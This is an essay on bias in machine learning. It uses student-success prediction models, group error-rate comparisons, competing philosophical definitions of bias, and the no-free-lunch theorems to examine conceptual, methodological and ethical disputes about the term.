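# Bias in machine learning as a conceptual, methodological and ethical problem

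## How a model learns from data, and what is disputed when it is called biased

To make a program with machine learning, people give a computer examples and a general procedure for finding patterns in them, and the computer works out the specific rule. Banks use these programs to estimate who will repay a loan, US courts to estimate who will offend again, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. People call such programs biased when they err more often about some groups than others, when they repeat an old prejudice, or when their estimates are consistently too high or too low. These are different complaints, and researchers have not agreed on one meaning of bias. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of the field, found both a technical conception, in which bias is a persistent departure from accuracy, and a "sociotechnical" one,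 which includes the social setting in which people build and use a system.

Complaints about biased algorithms predate the present technology. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Johnson describes a 1988 inquiry that found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. The program's writer had modelled it on the choices of the school's own staff. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. That controversy jump-started the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

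Few people in this debate doubt that something can go wrong, but they disagree about whether the fault lies in the data, the method, the concepts people bring to both, or the society the data describe. Following one model from start to finish makes the disagreement easier to understand.

### Predicting "student success"

Colleges increasingly use prediction programs to decide which students to support, according to *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025). The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) build their survey of the subject, *Algorithmic bias*, around such a program, and two studies supply real numbers. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and built a replica of its early warning system, the software that alerts advisers to students who may not finish.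 In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used data from a US national study that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002.

Building a model starts with a goal. A university may want to help struggling students, but Fazelpour and Danks point out that it may equally want to cut the cost of dropouts, improve its reputation or attract government money. Suppose it wants to help students, and its advisers have time to call only some of the new ones. The university wants them to call those who would otherwise leave without finishing.

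To train a model, developers must translate that loose goal into a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. The Ontario college already had one for administrative purposes. It counted students as successful if they completed the program within the allowed period, and as unsuccessful if they withdrew, failed or transferred elsewhere. Gándara and colleagues' target variable was whether a person held at least a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school.

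Each past student then becomes one row in a table. Some columns are features, the facts that the model may use to make its prediction. The Ontario study had 46 features, including high-school grades, program, first language, part of the postal code, age and gender; the US study had 27. Another column holds the label, which is the value of the target variable for that student (finished or did not finish). McConvey and colleagues kept only features that the college knows on the day a student enrols. A model that relied on end-of-term results would do well on old records but could not be used at enrolment, when those results do not yet exist.

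The next step is training, in which a learning algorithm takes in the labelled rows and returns a model, a rule that leads from features to a prediction. Fazelpour and Danks note that when people speak of a biased algorithm, they nearly always mean the model. Johnson explains the simplest version of training with skis and snowboards. The program plots every known object by its length and width. When a new object turns up, it finds the five known objects nearest to it and predicts the most common label among them. In Johnson's example, four of the five are snowboards and one is a ski, so the program answers "snowboard". For students, the same procedure might plot everyone by high-school average and age, then look up what became of the five past students most similar to the newcomer. If the records show that older students with low averages tend to leave, the predictions will reflect that pattern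 without anyone writing a rule for it. But the records don't determine whether to use five neighbours or fifty, or whether age should count towards similarity at all.

Most working systems use more complex methods. The Ontario replica, for example, uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. These methods still produce a model from labelled examples.

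A model that had memorised its examples would predict them perfectly, so developers hold some rows back for testing. McConvey and colleagues trained on half of the records (84,274) and kept a quarter (42,138) for the final test. They used the remaining quarter mainly to adjust the model's scores to match the observed frequencies. Gándara and colleagues trained on 80% and tested on 20%, repeated this with 30 random splits, and found that their models were right about 77% of the time. These tests measure only how well a model predicts the label, because the held-back rows carry the same kind of label as the training rows. Adding more rows from the same table would not show whether the label captures success.

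The model usually gives a new student a score. If four of the five nearest past students left without finishing, the score is 0.8. Ideally, the score equals the true probability of the outcome given the features. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write this probability as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y is the outcome and X is the features. A threshold turns the score into a decision, and students who score above it go on the adviser's list.

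The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that missing a student who will drop out does harm *m*, and that flagging a student who would have finished does harm *w*. For a student with score *p*, the average harm is *p* × *m* without a flag and (1 − *p*) × *w* with one. Flagging is therefore better when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *m*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If missing a student is four times as bad as flagging one needlessly, it drops to 1/5. The formula needs values for *w* and *m*, and the student records contain neither. The number of advisers also limits how many students a university can flag. In the Ontario study, the thresholds flagged between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which is roughly what the staff could handle.

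A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. A student flagged by the model may finish because an adviser calls and offers help, but the standard mathematics assumes that predictions have no effect on outcomes, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out. The Ontario college had run support programs for years, but McConvey and colleagues had no record of who took part. Some of the students counted as successes in their data may have succeeded because an earlier warning got them help.

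### Counting the errors

Two models can be right equally often and make quite different mistakes. In the following example, the outcome is leaving without finishing, and a student is "flagged" if the model predicts that outcome. The example uses two invented groups of 100 students each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| With the outcome | 50 | 20 |
| – flagged | 40 | 16 |
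| – not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Without the outcome | 50 | 80 |
| – flagged | 10 | 4 |
| – not flagged | 40 | 76 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 4 of 80 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, which is 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B.

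A student in A who will finish is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as a student in B who will finish. Yet a flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 80% of flagged students leave (40 of 50 in A and 16 of 20 in B). Which of these facts matters for fairness is a separate dispute, which centres on a mathematical result.

The standard definition of the false positive rate, used in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's chapter, is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people without the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes dividing by everyone flagged. Applied to the table, that gives 10 of 50 and 4 of 20, or 20% for each group, and the difference between A and B disappears.

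The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also be swapped. In both student studies, success is the "positive" result, so a false negative is a student who succeeded although the model predicted failure. In the table, that is a false positive. In the table's terms, the base rate in the US data is the share of students who did *not* earn a degree, which was 44% for Black students, 37% for Hispanic students, 28% for White students and 27% for Asian students. The 77% accuracy should be read against these rates, since predicting success for everybody would have been correct for 72% of the White students. One of the models that Gándara and colleagues tried was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Among students who graduated, it wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Among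 those who did not graduate, it wrongly predicted success for 65% of White and 73% of Asian students, but only 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

### Where people have to choose

Every step from goal to phone call requires human decisions. Someone has to define success, which is first a conceptual choice. Fazelpour and Danks list grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of a later employer and salary after graduation as candidates, and a university's choice among these would change the model it trains. The two real studies use different definitions, so a student who leaves one college, transfers and earns a bachelor's degree elsewhere counts as a failure in the Ontario study and a success in the American one. The Ontario label, which McConvey and colleagues call "an institutional artifact", also does not distinguish students who ran out of money from those who could not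 pass the exams. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain such problems more generally: people often invent the target variable for the task at hand, as lenders did with "creditworthiness".

Other choices are methodological, and concern how to record the thing and how to model it. In an example from Fazelpour and Danks, a survey handed out at the counselling office misses students who never go there. Similarly, a university has no grades for the applicants it turned away. In Ontario, McConvey and colleagues trained separate models for domestic and international students, because the two groups apply in different ways and leave different records. They also added artificial examples of the rarer outcome to the training data, so that the more common outcome would not dominate training. Many of these choices are technical, but some determine which differences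 the model, or anyone checking it, can detect. For example, the data McConvey and colleagues received combined non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing data into a single "unknown gender" group of 154 people.

The ethical choices concern whom a model's mistakes harm, and this can depend more on how the model is used than on what it contains. If a flag from the US random forest prompts a call from an adviser, the mistakes harm students who needed the call and did not get it. The model misses such students most often when they are White or Asian. If the university uses the same flag to turn applicants away, the mistakes harm people who would have graduated. This happens more often to Black and Hispanic students. Even a flag that brings help can hurt a student. McConvey and colleagues describe an invented but typical student, nineteen and the first in her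 family to attend college, who is managing well. The system flags her largely because of her postal code, her funding and her family's education, and the call feels to her like a judgment that she does not belong.

The three kinds of choice are hard to keep apart in practice. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades as the measure of success can help or harm students. Fazelpour and Danks consider the possibility that minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. Using first-year grades would then lower their predicted success, and a university that used the predictions to award financial aid would put those students at a further disadvantage. If it used the predictions to direct support instead, those students could benefit.

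### Three theses about where the fault lies

One view is that bias is an engineering defect that better data and methods can remove. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Mullainathan (2019) traces the racial bias of a widely used health-care program to "a subtle engineering choice" about what to measure, and reports a prototype that would correct it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) add that, under suitable rules, discrimination is easier to detect when a decision process uses an algorithm than when it relies on human judgment alone.

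A second thesis is that nobody can identify bias, let alone remove it, without settling questions about concepts and values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) states that "a judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline", meaning a view of how things ought to be. Johnson argues that when innocent-looking traits such as a zip code stand in for race, the problem "admits of no purely algorithmic solution".

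The third thesis is that the real fault lies with the institutions that use the predictions. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, reports the criticism that the term itself draws attention away from power and structural injustice, and that technical remedies for social problems obscure who is responsible. McConvey and colleagues give the example of a college that buys its warning system from a vendor. The college answers for the results, but under the contract the vendor chooses the features, target and training data.

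## What the word bias means

People who disagree about where the fault lies often use "bias" in different senses. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word to an Old French term for a slant. It entered English through the game of bowls, in which the balls roll in a curve because they are heavier on one side, which is not a defect. Several modern senses keep this idea of leaning but differ in what the lean is measured against.

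In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs from the true value on average. A scale that always adds two kilograms is biased, while a scale whose errors average out to zero is only imprecise.

In machine learning, "inductive bias" means the assumptions that lead a learning method to one generalization rather than others that fit the data equally well. Every learning method needs such assumptions. The nearest-neighbour program described earlier, for example, relies on the assumption that students with similar records will have similar outcomes.

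In psychology, cognitive biases are systematic departures from logic or probability theory in human judgment. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts two views of them. Kahneman and Tversky, who laid the foundation for this research, treated them as errors. People using the "availability heuristic", for instance, judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Gigerenzer answered that such shortcuts are useful adaptations and often work as well as slower methods.

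Legal and moral biases are departures from legal and moral norms. Most public complaints about biased algorithms concern these biases, particularly social bias. A system is socially biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups differently in ways that a legal or moral norm condemns.

A model can be biased in one sense and not in another. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, consider a program that helps allocate health care. Developers who think the current distribution is unjust might train the program on data that show the distribution they want. They would then have made its estimates statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard.

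Conversely, a lending model may be right on average about every group and still be legally biased. This can happen when it uses a trait that helps predict repayment but that the law forbids lenders to consider. If the developers remove the trait, the model will obey the law, but its estimates may become too high for some groups and too low for others.

Danks and London also use "statistical bias" more loosely, for any departure from population figures. They report that women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are statistically biased in this sense. To decide whether either is morally biased, one would need to know what a just distribution looks like and how the present one came about.

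### Sorting biases by their source

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an influential early taxonomy, Friedman and Nissenbaum set aside the neutral senses of the word and concentrated on systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly. Stinson (2022) describes their three kinds of bias in *Fuck the Algorithm*. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, who may not be aware of it. Technical bias comes from the technology, as when a screen is too small to show all the options. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

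Preexisting, technical and emergent bias overlap. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that detects bumps during car journeys and reports them to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones are more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the app directs repairs there. That looks like preexisting bias, because the inequality existed before the app. It also looks technical, because the app needs a certain kind of phone, and emergent, because the designers expected different users.

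Danks and London distinguish five sources of bias. The first is the training data. If the developers of a self-driving car meant for all of the United States collect their data only in Pittsburgh, the car will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs. "Focus" bias arises when a model uses information it should not use, or ignores information that would make it more accurate. "Processing" bias lies in the learning method itself. Developers often introduce it on purpose, for example by smoothing out irregularities in the data so that the model does not learn from noise. "Transfer" bias arises when someone uses a model in the wrong context, such as taking the American car to Britain, where people drive on the left. The last source is misinterpretation by whoever uses the output. A surveillance system might give each person a "surveillance value" that measures uncertainty about who the person is, and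 its operators might read this as the probability of wrongdoing.

A bias's category in this scheme can depend on what the developers intended. If they had meant the car for worldwide use, its mistakes in Britain would count as training data bias, even though the car, the data and the mistakes would be the same.

Danks and London built the taxonomy to support their complaint that public debate mixes up so many kinds and sources of bias that the term "has little coherent content". Their example is the controversy over programs that predict reoffending. They conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative, because it does not specify a norm, how far the algorithm departs from it, or whether the departure is objectionable. This criticism is fair when nothing more is said, but ProPublica's charge against COMPAS was more specific. ProPublica compared how often the program wrongly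 flagged Black and white defendants, although people can dispute whether that is the right comparison.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard. That seems too broad, because every crime deviates from a legal standard and few crimes are biases. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defines it more narrowly as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, explains that "genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical, and gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels only the bookings of Black women. The driver systematically breaks a moral norm against discrimination. A driver who cancelled bookings at random would be unreliable but not biased.

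This theory is appealing partly because it explains why accusations of bias tend to provoke counter-accusations. Two people who accept different norms will each see the other as departing from the correct one. The theory also helps explain why people rarely find bias in themselves. They check their views against their own norms, and their views usually fit those norms.

Some systematic departures do not look like bias, however. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly also discusses people who make the same mistake in every long division. Arithmetic is not a convention in the way pronunciation may be, so this example is harder to place outside the theory. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds a basketball referee who always penalizes the attacking player in a situation where the rules blame the defender. The referee is incompetent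 but treats both teams equally, and few people would call the referee biased.

Kelly observes that typical biases break a symmetry norm, which requires people to treat like cases alike. The bad referee treats both teams alike, and the person who says "girdle" treats every "Gödel" alike, which would explain why neither seems biased. Symmetry also covers harmless cases. People expect a coin's two faces to come up equally often, so they call the coin biased, without blaming it, if one face comes up more often.

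Kelly does not think that people should always respect symmetry. In an old philosophical story, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer one over the other. A donkey that always went left would break the symmetry and survive.

Philosophers disagree about whether the harmless cases count as bias. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognizing a sense of "bias" that carries no criticism. Kelly, in *In defense of bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that everyone who uses the word without criticism is misusing it. A familiar argument about machine learning is that learning is impossible without bias, so bias is not always bad. If Berker is right, what learning requires is not really bias, and the argument cannot be used to defend anyone accused of bias in the critical sense.

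### Bias as a way of settling what the evidence leaves open

Johnson and the philosopher Antony start with harmless cases of bias. Antony (2022) points out that the basic meaning of "bias" is only a "bent or tendency". Their theory concerns underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible conclusions. They define a bias as an assumption that does not come from the evidence and that systematically narrows the possible conclusions. Johnson sums this up as "bias exists anywhere induction does", where induction means any inference that goes beyond what the evidence strictly implies.

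Johnson's main example is a printed circle that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom. A bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below, or flat ink on a page could all produce this pattern. People see a bump because the human visual system works as though light comes from above. This is a mistake for the printed circle, but outdoors the assumption is usually correct. If humans had evolved in the deep sea, with light coming mostly from below, they would probably see a hollow.

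This case is harder to explain with a theory on which every bias is a fault. The assumption about light breaks no obvious norm, and people would see worse without it. Kelly can still classify it as a harmless asymmetry, because it favours one direction over another.

The biased coin is a problem for Johnson and Antony. Antony uses it to show that the word "bias" can be neutral. A bent coin has a tendency, so it fits the dictionary definition from which Antony starts. But it does not fit the theory built on that definition, in which a bias settles what the evidence leaves open, because a coin has no evidence and reaches no conclusion.

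The person who says "girdle" is a less clear case. An English speaker who sees the name in print has to guess how it sounds, because the spelling doesn't settle it. On this theory, the reading habits behind the guess would count as a bias, though a fairly innocent one. If the speaker has since heard the correct pronunciation many times, the evidence settles the question, and there is less for the theory to explain.

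Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, raises a similar problem. Johnson, who credits Kelly with the objection, admits that this bias looks more like disregarding evidence than choosing between equally good conclusions. A defender could say that the habit evolved from ways of dealing with real uncertainty, but Johnson grants that it is difficult to find out what that uncertainty was.

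### Bias as broken symmetry in AI

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias entirely in terms of Kelly's idea of symmetry, as a violation of a "contextually relevant symmetry standard". Such violations can occur in how developers collect data, how much they collect about each group, how a method handles each data point, and how often the finished model is wrong about different people. Many of them are desirable. A hospital should give more to patients at greater risk, and a model should reflect the unevenness of the world it represents.

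Waters and Honenberger then give three reasons why a bias may be unacceptable:

- **Error:** it makes some part of the system a less accurate picture of what it should represent.
- **Unfair inequality:** it distributes resources, attention or portrayal unfairly between people.
- **Process:** it departs from a valid ideal of reasoning or procedure, such as the rules of probability.

A bias can be objectionable in more than one way. Suppose a charity has promised to rank requests for emergency food by need and then by distance, but puts requests from certain areas last however great the need. It has broken its own procedure and has probably treated people unfairly. Waters and Honenberger add that a bias of any of these kinds may still be tolerable. For example, a system with an unfair distribution might make even the worst-off people better off, and there might be no fairer system available.

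Waters and Honenberger's earlier version, *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2024), presented the three classes as kinds of broken symmetry: between a model and what it represents, between groups, and between a process and an ideal process. That stretches the idea of symmetry a long way. If a mismatch between a model and reality is a broken symmetry, then so is a mismatch between "girdle" and the right pronunciation, and the definition again amounts to "deviation from a standard". Waters and Honenberger reject that definition because it would count an athlete who falls short at a team tryout as biased. The 2025 version avoids this problem by treating the classes as reasons for objecting to an asymmetry. Its definition still depends heavily on the words "contextually relevant", though, because almost any two things are alike in some respect.

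### Four people who turn Mary down

Johnson compares four evaluators who each reject Mary, an applicant for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely supports equality, but Mary somehow seems less suitable to her, for reasons she could not defend if questioned. MatGPT is a program trained on records of past students' careers, in which most of the successful students are men. Dr. R looks only at standardized test scores and avoids information about gender, but Mary's scores are low.

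On Johnson's theory, Mr. T, Ms. O and MatGPT have the same bias. Each goes from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Mr. T does so through a stated belief, Ms. O through an unconscious association, and MatGPT by measuring how much Mary resembles the successful students in its records. Johnson uses this to explain why bias is so hard to remove. A good argument might change Mr. T's mind, but it would not affect Ms. O's association or MatGPT's records.

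On Kelly's theory, an evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades or fails to treat her with respect is biased. That fits Mr. T and Ms. O well. MatGPT is not capable of respect, so a critic needs some other norm. If the program underestimates women, it violates a norm of accuracy. But if women in the records really did have fewer successful careers, perhaps because mathematics departments treated them badly, the program's predictions might be accurate. The critic would then need a moral norm that applies to the program or to the university using it. Johnson leaves the question of which norms apply to artificial systems to future research.

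Dr. R is the hardest of the four cases. Johnson suggests that this procedure could still be biased against women if unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and their exclusion. Nobody could discover this bias by examining the procedure alone. An account based on symmetry gives two answers. Dr. R treats applicants with equal scores equally, but if some of them had no chance to prepare, Dr. R does not treat applicants of equal ability equally. The university cannot determine from the idea of symmetry or the idea of a norm which kind of equality it owes its applicants.

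### What a definition is for

Kelly and Johnson both offer what the philosopher Carnap called an explication, which replaces a messy concept with a sharper one for some purpose. Neither claims to capture every ordinary use of "bias". Zoologists sharpened the concept of fish in this way when they excluded whales. People who had called whales fish were using English correctly, but the narrower category was more useful in biology.

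An explication may therefore depart from common usage, provided that it serves its purpose and does not depart too far. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks that Kelly's departs too far. For example, someone might regularly conclude that it has rained because the street is wet and rain always makes it wet. This is a systematic logical error, so Kelly's theory counts it as bias.

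The theories also serve different purposes. Kelly wants to understand what people are doing when they call each other biased, so it helps to treat the word as a criticism. Johnson wants to compare how minds and machines get from evidence to conclusions, and to find biases that are not conscious beliefs. A neutral concept is better for that purpose because one can look for the assumption first and judge it afterwards. Waters and Honenberger want to help developers decide which biases to keep, and their three reasons help more with that than their definition does.

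A neutral concept of bias has a drawback when someone has been harmed. A woman whom the St George's program unfairly rejected would learn little from hearing that it relied on assumptions, since every program does. Johnson accepts that the theory needs a separate account of what makes some biases bad. Kelly includes the badness in the definition, but then has to say which norms are genuine. Either way, someone has to defend a norm. This supports the thesis that people cannot identify social bias without taking a position on values, but the thesis does not extend to every kind of bias. If the true value is known, anyone can check whether an estimate is too high on average without settling a moral question.

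### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared the output of a program that turns blurred photographs into sharp ones. It had turned a blurred but recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. A bitter public argument followed between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team.

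Stinson, a philosopher, argues that the disagreement comes partly from different meanings of the word "algorithm". Calling an algorithm biased sounds absurd if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, but an algorithm can obviously be biased if the word means a whole system in use, such as face recognition in a police force. Stinson chooses a meaning between these two, common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task. The same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

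Alphabetical order is a simple example. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes. The boards could not hire teachers quickly enough, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The list of names had no errors, so the problem could not be solved by correcting the data. Stinson once supervised an exam for the Z section of a large course, where nearly all the students were Asian. Alphabetical order did no harm there because those students had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

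A defender of LeCun might say that the boards misused a neutral rule. But some algorithms include a goal that favours one group whenever the data have a certain shape. A common method called k-means divides data points into a chosen number of clusters, each with a centre, and tries to keep the points close to their centres. Imagine using it to place two clinics along a road. A hundred people live at kilometre 0, another hundred at kilometre 10, and a group of five at kilometre 30. Clinics at 0 and 10 give a total distance of 100 km, all of it travelled by the five. Clinics at 5 and 30 would give the five their own clinic and leave the two larger groups to share the other, but the total would be 1,000 km, because 200 people would travel 5 km each. A method that minimizes total distance therefore chooses 0 and 10. (The standard version of k-means squares the distances, which gives almost the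 same result here.)

The address records in this example are complete and correct, so better data would not change the result. But if the planners minimized the average distance for whichever group is worst off, they would put a clinic at or near kilometre 30. Stinson reports that Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) changed k-means in a similar way, so that a small, distant group gets its own cluster. Whether the original method is unfair depends on what the clusters are for, but its tendency to neglect small, distant groups does not come from faulty data.

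Stinson's title comes from a slogan that students shouted at protest marches in the UK in 2020. The pandemic had led the UK to cancel its university entrance exams, and an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. Grades tended to fall at state schools and rise at private ones. If no student at a school had ever received an A*, the top grade, the algorithm could not award one there, whatever the student's own record. Stinson blames the model, because the data included every school's results. The model's rule tied each student's grade closely to the school's past results, and adding more of those results would not have weakened that link, even if the inequality entered through them.

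LeCun was right that training data can change what a model does, and better data may have been the best remedy for the blurred photographs, but data are not always the source of a bias. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. Finding a bias in the data does not show whether the people who collected them were careless. It is hard to say whether the Toronto boards should have foreseen the delay, but their rule disadvantaged the same children either way.

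### How researchers use the word

Two recent studies looked at what researchers mean by "bias". For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi and colleagues searched several databases for papers with the word in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 16,464. They removed duplicates, papers not in English and papers published before 2001, then kept only the 6,520 that also used terms from AI. They identified 39 topics in the abstracts using topic modelling, a computer method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They dropped 15 topics that did not reappear reliably when they repeated the analysis, and six more that were incoherent or irrelevant.

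They sorted the remaining 18 topics into four themes: applications such as medicine and computer vision (six topics), algorithms (five), data (four), and social and ethical bias (three). In several topics, researchers add bias on purpose. For example, some computer vision researchers build in the human tendency to look at the centre of a scene, because this helps a program predict what people will notice.

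Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the research community has "divergent conceptions" of bias and needs a more cohesive understanding. But their method probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a search for the word "bias" also finds uses unrelated to discrimination. In a neural network, a "bias" is a number added to the input of an artificial neuron, like the constant *b* in the equation of a line, *y* = *ax* + *b*. In medical imaging, a "bias field" is a smooth distortion in a scan.

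Ghosh and Wilson avoided this problem by including only studies of bias that concerns human identity or a slant in content, such as political bias. They searched ten years of work from four leading AI and language research venues, read 727 abstracts, and selected 189 papers. They took only the first 250 search results from two of the venues, so their collection is a sample. Of the selected papers, 34 defined bias in words. The other 155, or 82%, did not, although Blodgett and colleagues had urged researchers to do so in a 2020 review of 146 papers.

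The 82% figure can mislead because it combines two groups. In 61 papers, the researchers gave only examples of bias. In the other 94, they defined it mathematically. One such paper measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the number of pictures of each gender. This is a definition, and a more exact one than many definitions in words, so only about a third of the papers had none at all. But the formula doesn't explain why the numbers should be equal, or for which searches they should be.

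The formulas can also hide differences that matter. Ghosh and Wilson quote a paper that starts from a stereotype score *s*, the percentage of test items on which a language model prefers the stereotyped version. The paper's formula divides the smaller of *s* and 100 − *s* by 0.5, so a model with no preference gets 100, and a preference for the stereotype lowers the result as much as an equal preference against it. A model that chooses the stereotype 60% of the time gets 80, and so does a model that chooses it 40% of the time.

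Researchers often choose what to measure based on the data available. Ghosh and Wilson found that 151 of the 189 papers dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity, and 25 with nationality. Some researchers explained that large datasets with gender labels were easy to get. Of the papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

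## Assumptions and value judgments in every learning method

Johnson and Antony hold that evidence alone never settles a conclusion about new cases. For machine learning, one can prove this by counting.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine a program that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, bright in colour, and free of bad smells. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the program has records of six kinds, none of them tasty. Those records eliminate 252 rules and leave four, which differ only on the two kinds missing from the records.

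| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds on record | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright, bad smell | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, no bad smell | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

The four remaining rules all fit the six records perfectly, but they split two against two on each untried bowl. Whatever the program predicts for the pair, it will be completely right under one rule, half right under two and completely wrong under the fourth. Most people would expect the last two bowls to be bad as well. That may be sensible, but it relies on an assumption beyond the records, for instance that similar bowls taste alike.

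Another record would not help, because two rules would still remain after a seventh bowl, and they would give different predictions for the eighth. After the eighth, the program would have a complete list and nothing left to predict.

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Mitchell considered a learner that keeps every rule that fits its examples and lets the rules vote on a new case. The vote is always a tie, so the learner needs some basis besides fit with the examples for preferring one rule to another. Mitchell called any such basis a bias, and textbooks now call it inductive bias.

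A strong inductive bias lets a program learn from very few examples. If the oatmeal program considers only rules in which at most one feature matters, it has eight rules to choose from: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature. Four bad bowls can then be enough to identify a single rule. If one bowl has none of the three features and each of the others has a different one, only "never tasty" fits, and the program predicts that the other four kinds are bad too. But if oatmeal is tasty exactly when it is hot, bright and free of bad smells, the program would be wrong about the only tasty kind, because its assumption excluded the true rule.

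### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer developed this kind of counting into the "no-free-lunch" theorems. In the basic version, every learning algorithm has an average error of 1/2 across all possible ways of labelling the inputs it has not seen, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing between models by testing them on data held back from training. On his reading, for example, it has no more formal justification than picking the model with the *worst* test results.

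That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The theorems count only errors on unseen inputs, and in the basic version every mistake counts the same. They also assume that an algorithm is a fixed procedure whose only input is data. The most disputed assumption is that every possible labelling of the unseen inputs is equally probable.

Equal weights are themselves an assumption. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Rao and colleagues (1995) pointed out that under equal weights both labels remain equally likely for the next example, however many examples one has seen. The theorem then shows only that no algorithm learns well where learning is impossible. Equal weights also depend on how one describes the possibilities. With the labels "tasty" and "not tasty", an untried bowl of oatmeal has a probability of 1/2 of being tasty. Splitting the second label into "bland" and "burnt" lowers that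 probability to 1/3 without any change in the oatmeal.

Wolpert argued that users of an algorithm must show that the real world is one that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is Wolpert's, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on giving every possible world equal weight, and nobody has justified doing so.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For any algorithm that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For every algorithm, there is a situation in which its expected error is above 1/4 although another algorithm makes no errors. So no single algorithm does well in every situation, but some may still be better than others for a given purpose.

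Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods need more than data as input. Empirical risk minimization, for instance, also needs a set of candidate rules, which the developers choose. It picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the set is restricted enough, the sample is large enough, and past and future cases come independently from the same source, the method will very probably pick a rule almost as good as the best in the set. This guarantee is a reason to prefer it to a method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes. But the best rule in the set may be poor. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg concludes that such a justification is always relative to the chosen set, and that no set has an absolute justification.

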